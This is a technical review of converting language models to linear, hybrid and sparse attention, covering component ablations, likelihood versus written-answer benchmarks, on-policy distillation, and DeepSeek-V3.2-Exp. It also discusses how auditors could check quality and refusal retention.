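Training has two stages. The first, attention transfer, trains each new layer to match the output of the layer it replaces, as other hybridization methods do, but adjusts only the feature maps and $\gamma$. In the second, the new layers replace the original ones, and the model is trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to predict the next token. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank of 8 that Zhang and colleagues chose, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The 40 million training tokens came from 50,000 examples of instructions with answers.

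The six benchmarks were PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), WinoGrande (working out which of two things a sentence refers to) and MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B averaged 72.0 before conversion and 70.7 after. MMLU accounted for the whole loss, falling from 66.6 to 52.8, while the average of the other five rose from 73.1 to 74.2.

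### Switching off one part at a time

Benfeghoul and colleagues rebuilt LoLCATs on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained on educational web text in samples of 1,024 tokens, and they replaced the learned balance with a fixed half-and-half average. Because a rebuild can introduce faults of its own, they also tested the Llama 3.1 8B conversion that Zhang and colleagues had published, using the LoLCATs code. The component ablation itself was simple. They set the output of one part to zero while the model ran, with no retraining, and repeated the benchmarks. These are the averages over all six:

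| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B (published conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| None | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

The Mistral-7B hybrid scored about the same with and without its linear attention. With linear attention alone, it did no better than with no attention at all. Both scores were close to the average of about 33 expected from random guessing, since two of the benchmarks offer two answers and the others usually offer four. The paper also lists each score as a percentage of the source model's, which makes the linear-only result look respectable at 51 percent, although guessing would get 49 percent.

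In Llama 3 8B, removing the linear attention lowered the average score by 1.47 points. About three quarters of that loss came from HellaSwag, which fell from 71.62 to 65.08. In the published conversion, removing it lowered MMLU from 58.89 to 55.63 but raised WinoGrande from 70.09 to 74.11. Linear attention evidently affected that model's answers, but these two changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

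The model's low scores with linear attention alone suggest that the window and the linear attention had not learned to do the same job. If they had, the model would have kept much of its score. This evidence is limited, though, because linear attention in these models normally receives only tokens outside the window, so it has no input on a 50-token question. The paper does not say whether the linear-only test lifted that restriction. If it did not, even excellent linear attention would have scored near chance on short questions.

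### Why the benchmarks missed it

The same restriction explains why the problem went unnoticed. Benfeghoul and colleagues blame the habit of testing hybrids on commonsense benchmarks, and their tables support this. The rebuilt Mistral-7B scores 68.35 on WinoGrande both with and without linear attention. Removing linear attention also leaves the WinoGrande score unchanged in every model they later repaired. WinoGrande's sentences probably fit inside the 64-token window, in which case linear attention cannot affect the score, however well or badly it works. HellaSwag scores depend much more on linear attention, presumably because its passages often run past the window.

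When Zhang and colleagues tested the components of their method, they left out the decisive comparison, which was the window without linear attention. On Llama 3 8B, linear attention alone averaged 55.32 after both training stages, and adding the window raised that to 70.66. With a different feature map, T2R, and the same window, the hybrid averaged 68.28 after both stages but only 39.52 when they skipped attention transfer. Poorly trained linear attention can therefore sharply lower a hybrid's score even when the window is present, and part of the benefit of attention transfer may be that it prevents this.

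Their paper also contains good evidence that the linear part can work, given the right training. They hid a five-digit number in 8,192 tokens of filler and asked the converted Llama 3 8B to repeat it. The model never succeeded after training on the usual instruction data, but it always did after training on examples of the same task, even when the number was near the beginning. The windows alone could not have carried the number that far, because each of the 32 layers can move information at most 63 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens in all.

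*Liger* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had reported an earlier sign of the imbalance in March 2025. Its related conversion averages a 64-token attention window with gated linear attention, a version that gradually fades old memories. The converted Llama 3 8B averaged 67.6 with both parts, 66.2 without the linear attention and 54.2 without the window. The paper presented these figures as support for both components, though removing the window lowered the average by 13.4 points and removing the linear attention lowered it by only 1.4. The imbalance is milder than in LoLCATs, since 54.2 is far above guessing. It is also harder to interpret, because the paper leaves unclear whether each reduced version was trained separately. If so, 54.2 shows what linear attention can learn by itself, which may be more than it contributed to the hybrid.

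In the same paper, Lan and colleagues ran LoLCATs on Mistral-7B themselves and got an average of 59.8, compared with the 70.7 that Zhang and colleagues had reported. Random seeds are unlikely to explain the gap, because the averages from three seeds on Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of only 0.33. The two teams probably used different settings or software, which published descriptions of methods often don't fully specify.

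### Tracing the fault to the training target

To find the cause, Benfeghoul and colleagues compared LoLCATs with HedgeHog, an earlier method that converts a model to linear attention with no window. A HedgeHog-style conversion of Mistral-7B averaged 46.94 after attention transfer and 50.75 after two rounds of LoRA. The model performs poorly, but its linear attention clearly contributes. They then swapped components between the two methods one at a time, stopping each conversion after attention transfer and testing the linear attention alone.

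The most important ingredient was the target that the new layers learn to match. HedgeHog trains them to reproduce the source model's attention weights, the share that each earlier token receives. A second option is to train linear attention to reproduce the layer's whole output. LoLCATs trains the blend of window and linear attention to reproduce that output. The averages for linear attention alone were:

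| Training target | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, half-size feature map | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46.94 | 43.25 | 34.59 | 34.82 |
| Output, from linear attention alone | 47.23 | 42.60 | 38.22 | 35.45 |
| Output, from the blend (LoLCATs) | 35.41 | 34.59 | 33.86 | 33.87 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.40 | 34.17 | 34.11 |

For Mistral-7B, the blended target lowers the score by about 12 points and leaves linear attention scoring close to chance. The formula suggests why. The window uses the source model's own method on the most recent tokens, so when those tokens carry most of the attention, the window already comes close to the target and the linear part has little error left to correct. A learned $\gamma$ could make this worse by shifting the balance further towards the window, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the rebuilt models had the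 same fault with a fixed balance.

LoLCATs also halves the size of HedgeHog's feature map, which lowered Mistral-7B's score by about 4 points under the two better targets. The drop did not come from the choice of function inside the feature map. LoLCATs uses a softmax, which scored 46.94, slightly above HedgeHog's exponential (46.11) and far above ReLU (36.07), a simpler function that some other conversions use.

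The diagnosis is weaker for the Llama models. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear attention did little better than guessing with every target tested, so changing the target alone would probably not have fixed the published conversion. Benfeghoul and colleagues know of no successful conversion of either Llama model to linear attention alone, and they leave the reason to future work.

### Three remedies, and what they recovered

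The simplest remedy trains linear attention by itself, as HedgeHog does, and adds the sliding window only at inference. The second, HedgeCATs, also trains linear attention alone first, then briefly fine-tunes both parts together. The third, scheduled sliding-window dropout, switches the window off at random during fine-tuning so the model has to use the linear part. The best version used a window of 32 tokens instead of 64 and switched it off 90 percent of the time in the first round of training, 75 percent in the second and 50 percent after that.

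The table gives the average with both parts, followed by the points lost when linear attention is switched off:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Lost without linear | Llama 3 8B | Lost without linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs, rebuilt | 65.48 | −0.08 | 67.55 | 1.47 |
| Window added afterwards | 66.02 | 4.36 | 67.91 | 6.08 |
| HedgeCATs, one round | 65.85 | 0.76 | 68.99 | 2.97 |
| Scheduled dropout, five rounds | 66.30 | 2.26 | 68.58 | 3.93 |

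Every remedy made the models depend more on linear attention, but the overall scores rose by less than 1.5 points. The dependence grew mainly because the models scored worse with the window alone. Adding Mistral-7B's window afterwards, for example, lowers its window-only score from 65.56 to 61.66 and raises the full hybrid's score by only half a point. HedgeCATs barely changed the balance in Mistral-7B. Further fine-tuning also tended to reduce linear attention's contribution again. In Llama 3 8B, that contribution fell from 2.97 points after one round to 1.72 after five under HedgeCATs, and from 5.47 to 3.93 under scheduled dropout.

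Llama 3.1 8B recovered 94.11 percent of the source model's performance when Benfeghoul and colleagues added the window without fine-tuning, although they say that all three remedies recover more than 95 percent. The published LoLCATs conversion averages 71.08, while none of their repaired versions of Llama 3.1 8B exceeds 68.78. This contradicts their claim that the LoLCATs hybrids consistently score below the repaired ones, though the claim does hold for the LoLCATs models they rebuilt. The figures for Llama 3 8B with an added window also need checking, because the paper prints identical scores before and after the first round of fine-tuning.

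Working linear attention is worth having mainly because it should help with text longer than the window. None of the six benchmarks tests this properly, so the remedies remain unproven on such text.

### What a fixed-model audit would have concluded

Suppose a buyer requires an average of at least 65 on the six benchmarks. The rebuilt Mistral-7B hybrid scores 65.48, so the auditor is right to pass it. Comparing it with the source model would also correctly show that the conversion lowered the average by 2.78 points. Neither result would have revealed that linear attention did almost nothing, because both measure the hybrid as a whole.

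The ablation shows that a 64-token window is enough to answer these questions. Without it, a reader who saw the hybrid keep 96 percent of its source model's score would naturally conclude that linear attention is a good substitute for full attention. The score is weak evidence of how the model will handle a contract or a long conversation, where most of the text lies outside the window. Anyone who only needs answers to short questions could save compute by deleting the linear attention, without losing the score.

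A buyer who asks only short questions therefore loses nothing by relying on the fixed-model audit, but one who chose the hybrid for long documents would be relying on a component that the benchmarks barely exercised. None of the six benchmarks measures refusals, and Zhang and colleagues called it an open question whether this kind of conversion preserves a model's guardrails.

The paper reports averages and benchmark scores for the ablation but no question-by-question results, a gap that is easy to fix. Comparing the hybrid with its ablated version on each question would show whether Mistral-7B's difference of 0.08 points reflects gains and losses that mostly cancel out.

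### Hybrids that need their linear attention

Some hybrids do rely on their linear attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* tested Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H models on a small lookup task. Each prompt listed eight pairs of words, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the partner of one word. Removing only the first linear-attention layer cut accuracy from at least 99 percent to 5 percent or less, even though all the full-attention layers remained.

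The developers trained these models as hybrids from the start, with linear and full attention in separate layers, so every later layer learned to use the linear layers' output. LoLCATs instead added linear attention to an already trained Transformer, in the same layers as sliding-window attention that could already perform most of each layer's function.

However, sharing a layer with standard attention does not by itself leave linear attention unused. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested Falcon-H1-0.5B, which runs attention and a Mamba-2 memory side by side in every layer. Its developers trained both from the start, and the memory receives all the tokens, including recent ones. Switching off the memory lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8 to 22.4 percent, and switching off attention lowered it to 22.8 percent,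 both near chance.

These studies also show that ablation can mislead. In Qwen3.5-9B, *Who Asks, Who Answers* removed the block of linear layers just before the full-attention layer that first performs the lookup. The share of attention that the full-attention layer gave to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent because later layers compensated. In a second experiment, the researchers copied the block's output at the final position from one prompt into another that had the same word list but a different question. In 99 percent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. An auditor who finds that a component seems dispensable should therefore try transplanting its output as well as removing it.

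A large drop in score after removing a component can be just as misleading. Borobia and colleagues removed all 18 linear-attention layers from the 24-layer Qwen3.5-0.8B, along with the feed-forward parts of those layers, and its average over five benchmarks fell to 20.2 percent. When they removed 18 layers at random, it fell to 19.9 percent. Removing any three quarters of a model's layers ruins it, so the drop is little evidence about linear attention in particular. The necessary control is to remove the same amount of something else. The LoLCATs ablation needs a different control because its main finding is that removal had almost no effect. The auditor has to show that the test would have detected a working component, for instance by including questions whose answers lie more than 64 tokens back.

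## Hybrid models that score well and then fail when they write

QRWKV6-7B-Instruct is a conversion of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that replaces all of the full attention with linear attention. Under likelihood scoring, its average on four common benchmarks is 0.2 points below its source model's. *When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the gap grew to 20.8 points when both models had to write out their answers to the same benchmarks.

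### The same model under two kinds of test

| Benchmark | Source, likelihood | Build, likelihood | Source, written | Build, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
| Average | 72.10 | 71.95 | 82.03 | 61.25 |

The likelihood figures come from the paper that introduced the model. Kostelec and colleagues ran the written tests themselves and added three benchmarks that always require writing. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the source model scored 90.2 and the build scored 17.4. On HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks, the scores were 85.4 and 31.7. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit, they were 71.4 and 46.6.

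About half of the new gap comes from the source model doing better when it writes its answers. Its four-benchmark average rises by 9.9 points, while the build's falls by 10.7. On ARC-Challenge both models improve, the source by 32.7 points and the build by 6.1. Likelihood scoring had therefore overstated the build's performance and understated the source model's.

Some of the loss may come from answer formatting. The testing software extracts an answer from each reply, so it marks a right answer in an unexpected form as wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. The software and prompts also differed between the two kinds of test. But Raje and colleagues tested the same build separately and got 27.4 on GSM8K, against 91.9 for its source. The ten-point difference between the two teams' results suggests that settings matter, though both results are far below 90.

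Raje and colleagues say the model was built with RADLADS, although Kostelec and colleagues cite a different paper. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) reported in *RADLADS* that 350 to 700 million tokens of training were enough to convert Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights and keep their quality close to the original. Kostelec and colleagues say the evidence for RADLADS came entirely from likelihood-based tests.

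The published LoLCATs conversion of Llama 3.1 8B, whose linear attention contributed so little to its benchmark scores, has the same problem. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conversion averaged 69.9 on six language-understanding benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, against 74.0 for the source model. On seven benchmarks that require written answers, the conversion averaged 1.9. It scored zero on two sets of programming tasks, perhaps partly because the scoring software couldn't read its output.

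A conversion audit alone would not have caught this, and neither would a fixed-model audit. An auditor who compared QRWKV6 with its source under likelihood scoring would have found a loss of 0.2 points and passed the model.

### Recipes that change places

Likelihood scores can also mislead the people who design conversions. Kostelec and colleagues converted Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, and kept full attention in seven of them. They compared two ways to finish the training: distillation, and fine-tuning the student to predict the next token of a dataset. These are the results after 750 million tokens of each, with the training loss covering both prompts and answers:

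| | Source model | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, likelihood | 47.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 |
| HellaSwag, written | 39.0 | 21.9 | 33.0 |
| HumanEval, written | 35.3 | 0.6 | 20.1 |
| GSM8K, written | 57.5 | 27.9 | 10.5 |

On HellaSwag, the fine-tuned build ranks above both the distilled build and the source model when scored by likelihood, but comes last by a wide margin when the models write. It beat the source model on four of the seven likelihood measures, yet could solve almost none of the programming tasks.

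Kostelec and colleagues say that distillation consistently does better than fine-tuning on written tests, but GSM8K is an exception. Distillation scored higher there only when the training loss covered the answers alone, with 35.8 to 39.8 against 28.9 to 32.9 for fine-tuning.

In another experiment, they froze the full-attention layers during the last stage of training. Freezing raised written scores by 5.2 points on average and likelihood scores by only about half a point. A developer who looked only at likelihood might have concluded that freezing didn't matter. Raje and colleagues leave those layers trainable and still get good written results, so the benefit of freezing may depend on the rest of the recipe.

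### How one mistake affects the rest of an answer

Likelihood scoring never makes a model continue from its own output. When the model writes, each token it picks affects all the later ones. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, independently of the others. A 10-token answer then avoids such a mistake 99 percent of the time, a 300-token answer 74 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. Some of the worked solutions that Raje and colleagues print are about that long, so a model that writes them must be able to recover from its mistakes.

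Recovering from a wrong token may be harder with linear attention. In a full-attention layer, a later query can give the wrong token almost no weight. In a linear-attention layer, the token goes into a shared memory, where it can interfere with what the layer retrieves later. Raje and colleagues found that converted models sometimes fell into endless repetition or drifted into unrelated prose.

The usual training does little to prevent this. For a collection of texts $\mathcal{D}$, it minimizes

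$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the source model's distribution, $p_\theta$ is the student's, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the texts. The student predicts each position from the original text rather than from its own earlier predictions, so it never continues from its own mistakes. This is true even if the source model generated the texts.

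Raje and colleagues add training on text that the student writes. Given a prompt $x$, the student produces a continuation $y$ of $H$ tokens, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

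If the student makes a mistake at the tenth token, the source model now provides a target for the eleventh token based on text that includes the mistake.

The two distributions are also swapped in the divergence, which changes which errors training penalizes most. Suppose the source model gives each of two good next words a probability of 0.49 and a nonsense word 0.02. One student gives the good words 0.35 each and the nonsense word 0.30. Another gives the good words 0.90 and 0.08, and the nonsense word 0.02. The first formula gives a lower divergence for the student that often writes nonsense, 0.28 against 0.59. The second gives a lower divergence for the student that is overconfident about one good word, 0.40 against 0.58. The overconfident student is probably better for writing long answers.

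### Three stages, and a test of the third

On-Policy Attention Linearization, or OPAL, which Raje and colleagues published in September 2026, has three stages:

1. The usual layer-by-layer matching uses 100 million tokens.
2. The whole model trains with the fixed-text objective, on 600 million tokens in passages of about 4,000 tokens, then 300 million in passages of about 32,000.
3. The student writes 2 billion tokens and trains on them with the second objective. Its answers are at most 512 tokens long at first, and the limit doubles each time progress stalls, up to about 32,000.

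To test the third stage, they replaced the student's own text with text from datasets or from the source model. After 400 million tokens, the Qwen3-4B conversions had these scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on two years of AIME, a harder American contest:

| Text in the last stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
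| The source model's | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| From datasets | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |

Training on the source model's text worked hardly better than training on text from datasets, which fits the idea that student models need to train on their own mistakes. But the fixed-text versions apparently also used the first formula, so the comparison seems to change two things at once. The experiment also did not include an unconverted model. Full-attention models can fail when they write too, so these results do not show how much of the problem comes from the compressed memory.

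The same mismatch can arise when developers choose which layers keep full attention. The earlier method of Lan and colleagues judged every layer using the source model's internal states as input and let both kinds of attention contribute. In a finished hybrid, each layer uses only one kind and receives the errors of the layers before it. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* instead samples complete hybrids, runs them from start to finish and adapts their weights while choosing the layers. This raised average scores by 2.42 points on RULER and 1.08 on LongBench, which tests question answering and summarization on long documents.

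### What the new method recovered

Raje and colleagues compared their two conversions with seven published ones, three of which are in the table. "Kept" is the converted model's average score as a percentage of its source model's. In the retrieval tests, the model has to find numbers hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Build | Source model | Multiple-choice kept | Retrieval kept | Maths average | Maths kept |
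|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3% | 0.1% | 10.6 | 21.6% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 68.0% | 21.6 | 59.9% |
| HypeNet-5B | Qwen3-4B | 94.4% | 58.0% | 6.4 | 10.9% |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B | 86.9% | 100.0% | 67.6 | 83.4% |
| OPAL-MiMo | MiMo-7B-RL | 93.7% | 100.7% | 72.2 | 93.4% |

Zebra-Llama-8B was the best earlier conversion on retrieval and on average maths score. Its maths average of 21.6 is far below 67.6 and 72.2, but its source model averaged only 36.0. HypeNet-5B is a better comparison for OPAL-Qwen3 because they share a source model, although only OPAL trained its student to write out long reasoning before answering.

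A buyer who relied on multiple-choice scores would have chosen the wrong model. Of the nine conversions, OPAL-Qwen3 kept the smallest share of its source model's multiple-choice score, and QRWKV6 kept one of the largest.

The low multiple-choice score is also a real loss. OPAL-Qwen3 fell from 70.1 to 57.2 on MMLU and from 78.5 to 65.0 on ARC-Easy. It did worse on the hardest mathematics too, where its chance of solving a problem in one attempt fell from 73.8 to 52.5 percent on AIME 2024 and from 63.7 to 40.4 percent on AIME 2025. Another table in the same paper gives the last figure as 35.0 percent.

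OPAL-MiMo and its source model each solved 83.3 percent of AIME 2024 problems when given eight attempts per problem. With one attempt, the source model scored 73.3 percent and OPAL-MiMo scored 65.4 percent. The conversion seems to have made the model less reliable at problems it could still solve, which matters to people who ask only once.

OPAL's retrieval result may partly reflect practice, because the third stage included synthetic retrieval exercises of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues had already seen similar practice take a LoLCATs model from never finding a hidden number to always finding it. Raje and colleagues removed training data that overlapped with their test questions, but they report no retrieval scores for the fixed-text versions, so we can't tell from their results whether retrieval recovered because the student trained on its own text or because it practised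 retrieval.

The example prompts in their paper also hide the numbers among repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky, where anything unusual stands out. At 32,000 tokens, Kostelec and colleagues' hybrid found 94.8 percent of numbers hidden in a repeated sentence but only 58.4 percent of those hidden in essays. When it had to copy a 36-character code from the essays, it succeeded 19.6 percent of the time. Their source model scored 100 percent on all three tests.

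Averages can also hide losses within retrieval. When OPAL-MiMo had to find one of several labelled numbers in a 32,000-token text, its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 83.8 percent. Accuracy rose from 76.2 to 100 percent when it had to find several numbers at once, and its overall average was slightly above the source model's.

### The win-and-tie rate

Hauzenberger and colleagues propose a way to stop a few good results from hiding many bad ones. For each benchmark $b$, let $A_S(b)$ be the student's score and $A_T(b)$ the source model's. The student wins or ties within a tolerance $\alpha$ if

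$$A_S(b) \ge (1-\alpha)\,A_T(b)$$

With a tolerance of 0.05, the student must score at least 76 on a benchmark where the source model scores 80. The win-and-tie rate $C_\alpha$ is the share of benchmarks on which the student succeeds at tolerance $\alpha$. A conversion counts as lossless if $C_0 \ge 0.5$. The summary measure for each conversion is $\alpha^*$, the smallest tolerance at which $C_\alpha$ reaches 0.5.

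Their conversion of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows why this is stricter than an average. The converted model scored lower than its source on eight of 14 benchmarks, yet its average was slightly higher, at 0.96 against 0.95. The average rose because of MT-Bench, an AI judge's rating out of ten, which went from 5.20 to 5.96. The other 13 scores are fractions between 0 and 1, so this gain outweighed all the losses elsewhere. With no tolerance, the model's win-and-tie rate is 6 out of 14, or 43 percent, which narrowly misses the standard for a lossless conversion. Its $\alpha^*$ is 0.05.

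The threshold of one half has some logic, since two equally good models with noisy scores should each win about half of the benchmarks. But the rule doesn't limit how badly the student can do on the other half. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same build scored 0.22 and its source scored 0.36, a drop of 39 percent. The build could have scored zero without changing $\alpha^*$. If one of the 14 benchmarks had measured refusals, a build that never refused could still have had the same $\alpha^*$.

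An auditor could keep the formula and require every benchmark to fall within the tolerance. This build would then need a tolerance of 0.39 instead of 0.05 to pass. The result would still depend on which benchmarks were included. Hauzenberger and colleagues left long-text retrieval out of their 14 benchmarks and reported it separately. On texts of about 16,000 tokens, their conversions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B found a single hidden item 2.4 percent of the time, while both source models always found it.

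### What the training text tells an auditor

An auditor can anticipate some of these failures before running either model by checking the recipe, for example the length of the training texts. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, and Kostelec and colleagues on passages of at most that length, so there is little reason to expect good results on long documents from either recipe. On LongBench, with texts of 8,000 to 22,000 tokens, the best hybrid from Kostelec and colleagues averaged 14.5, compared with 26.6 for its source model.

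Text length does not fully explain these failures. The Qwen2.5-7B conversion from Hauzenberger and colleagues found a single item only 14.0 percent of the time at 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on, and 2.4 percent of the time at 16,384 tokens. Each of its layers combines a sliding window with a fixed-size memory. The window in their component tests covers 512 tokens, which is 12.5 percent of the shorter text and 3.1 percent of the longer one. The conversion's scores are close to what it would get if it could find an item only inside the window. Hauzenberger and colleagues did not test that explanation, but an auditor could do so by placing items at known distances from the end of the text and comparing the scores.

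An auditor can also learn from the recipe who wrote the training text. Kostelec and colleagues finished training on answers written by Qwen3 models, and Hauzenberger and colleagues used existing datasets. In both cases the text was fixed rather than generated by the student, so the auditor should test long written answers, look for repetition and count how many replies reach the length limit. If the developers trained on the student's own text, as Raje and colleagues did, the auditor should next check which tasks the prompts covered. OPAL's third stage consisted mostly of mathematics, general instructions and retrieval exercises, and the model still performs worse than the original on some tasks, including factual and commonsense questions.

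The auditor could also give the source model the same extra training as the build, which would show how much of a loss came from the training text and how much from the new attention. Hauzenberger and colleagues noticed that an ordinary Transformer also got substantially worse at long texts when they continued to train it without changing its attention.

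## Changed attention in large released models, and whether refusal survives

In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek moved its app and paid service to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model with 671 billion weights whose attention takes less compute. It cut its prices by more than half the same day. DeepSeek trained the model to be as comparable as possible to its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and published 14 benchmark scores for each, but no comparison of refusals.

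### How DeepSeek's sparse attention picks tokens

V3.2-Exp uses sparse attention, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, with a limit of 2,048 selected tokens. DeepSeek calls the component that selects them the lightning indexer. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), DeepSeek defines the indexer's score for current token $t$ and earlier token $s$ as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

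The indexer has $H$ heads, each with its own query $q_{t,j}$ and weight $w_{t,j}$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose there are two heads with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An earlier token whose products are 2 and −1 scores 1.4, and one whose products are 1 and 3 scores 1.6. The layer then runs ordinary attention over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its attention heads use the same selection.

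For a text of 131,072 tokens, this cuts the comparisons in the main attention by a factor of about 32. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but each score takes little computation because the indexer has few heads and can work at 8-bit precision. The software has to keep all the old keys and values, because a later token may select any of them, so the cache doesn't shrink as it does with linear attention.

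The losses should also differ from those of linear attention. If the indexer ranked tokens perfectly, any token it left out would have had less than 1/2,048 of the attention. Losing one such token hardly matters, but the attention lost from 100,000 of them can add up. Accuracy should therefore drop less on looking up one name in a long document than on a task that draws on the whole text, such as finding its most common words.

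In a text of up to 2,048 tokens, the indexer keeps every token, so the layer computes full attention. An auditor who tests refusals with one-line requests and short answers is therefore testing the retrained weights but not the sparse attention.

### A closely matched pair of models

DeepSeek trained the new attention in two steps, starting from the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus rather than the finished model. That checkpoint was saved before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

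In the first step, DeepSeek kept full attention running and trained only the indexer, to predict how full attention was distributed across tokens. The target for each token was the attention summed over all heads and rescaled to add up to one. This step used 2.1 billion tokens. In the second step, DeepSeek switched on token selection and trained all the weights on 943.7 billion tokens. It still trained the indexer to match the main attention, but only over the selected tokens, and trained the rest of the model to predict the next token. Unlike most hybrid conversions, which use distillation, this step did not train the model to match the source model's predictions.

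DeepSeek then repeated post-training with the pipeline, algorithm and data it had used for V3.1-Terminus. It trained a specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and programming, and used these models to generate training data for the final model. A last stage of reinforcement learning combined reasoning, agent tasks and what DeepSeek calls human alignment. For general requests, a reward model scored the answers against criteria written for each prompt.

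Few developers have published such a careful comparison, but the two models differ in more than their attention. V3.2-Exp was trained on about 946 billion more tokens than the checkpoint it started from. Its specialist models were trained from the new base model, so the data they generated can't have been identical to the data used for V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek also compares only one finished model of each kind, so the effect of a different random seed is unknown.

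What a refusal test shows depends on whether post-training came before or after the attention change. The conversions by Raje and colleagues and QRWKV6 both started from models that had already been through post-training, so their refusals had to survive the change. DeepSeek trained its model to refuse again after the change. A refusal test on DeepSeek's pair of models would therefore show whether the same post-training works equally well with sparse attention, not whether refusals survive a conversion.

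### What DeepSeek compared

These are the largest changes in each direction, plus two smaller ones. HMMT is a mathematics contest, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields, and BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web.

| Benchmark | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
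| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| BrowseComp | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese version | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, seven scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same. Without Codeforces, whose scores are ratings in the thousands, the average change is −0.1 points. Because eight of the 14 scores rose or stayed the same, the model would also count as lossless under the rule of Hauzenberger and colleagues. DeepSeek reported no error margins or question-by-question results, so readers can't tell whether a fall of 2.5 points is noise.

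DeepSeek attributes the lower scores on HMMT, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA to shorter reasoning. It says the gap closed in earlier checkpoints that produced about as many reasoning tokens as V3.1-Terminus, but it doesn't report their scores. The explanation is plausible, though the shorter reasoning in the released model is also a change in behaviour.

None of the 14 benchmarks is a dedicated test of long documents, where sparse attention is most likely to fail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on the next version, fills part of this gap with other people's results. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did consistently better on Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories. The two models also had close ratings on November 10 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. These results are reassuring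 because DeepSeek didn't write the tests and nobody had published the questions beforehand. But a voter who prefers a helpful answer may well vote against a refusal, so the close ratings don't show that the two models have similar refusal behavior.

Neither paper reports a refusal test or any other safety test that compares the models, and DeepSeek's model card has only the same 14 benchmarks. DeepSeek may have tested safety privately. A customer could learn from these documents that programming ability survived the change, but not whether refusal did.

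### Sixteen days to compare them

DeepSeek did let its customers compare the two models, by keeping V3.1-Terminus available until October 15 at the same price as the new one. According to DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*, customers only had to change the web address in their program to use the older model, and could confirm from a field in each reply which model had answered. The company asked for feedback, explaining that public benchmarks were not enough and that it needed wider testing by users to find problems in unusual cases.

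An outside auditor could have run a paired refusal test during those 16 days without special permission, because both models were open to black-box access under the same settings. A customer who heard about the change late would have had little time to test, but anyone with the hardware can still run the published weights of both models.

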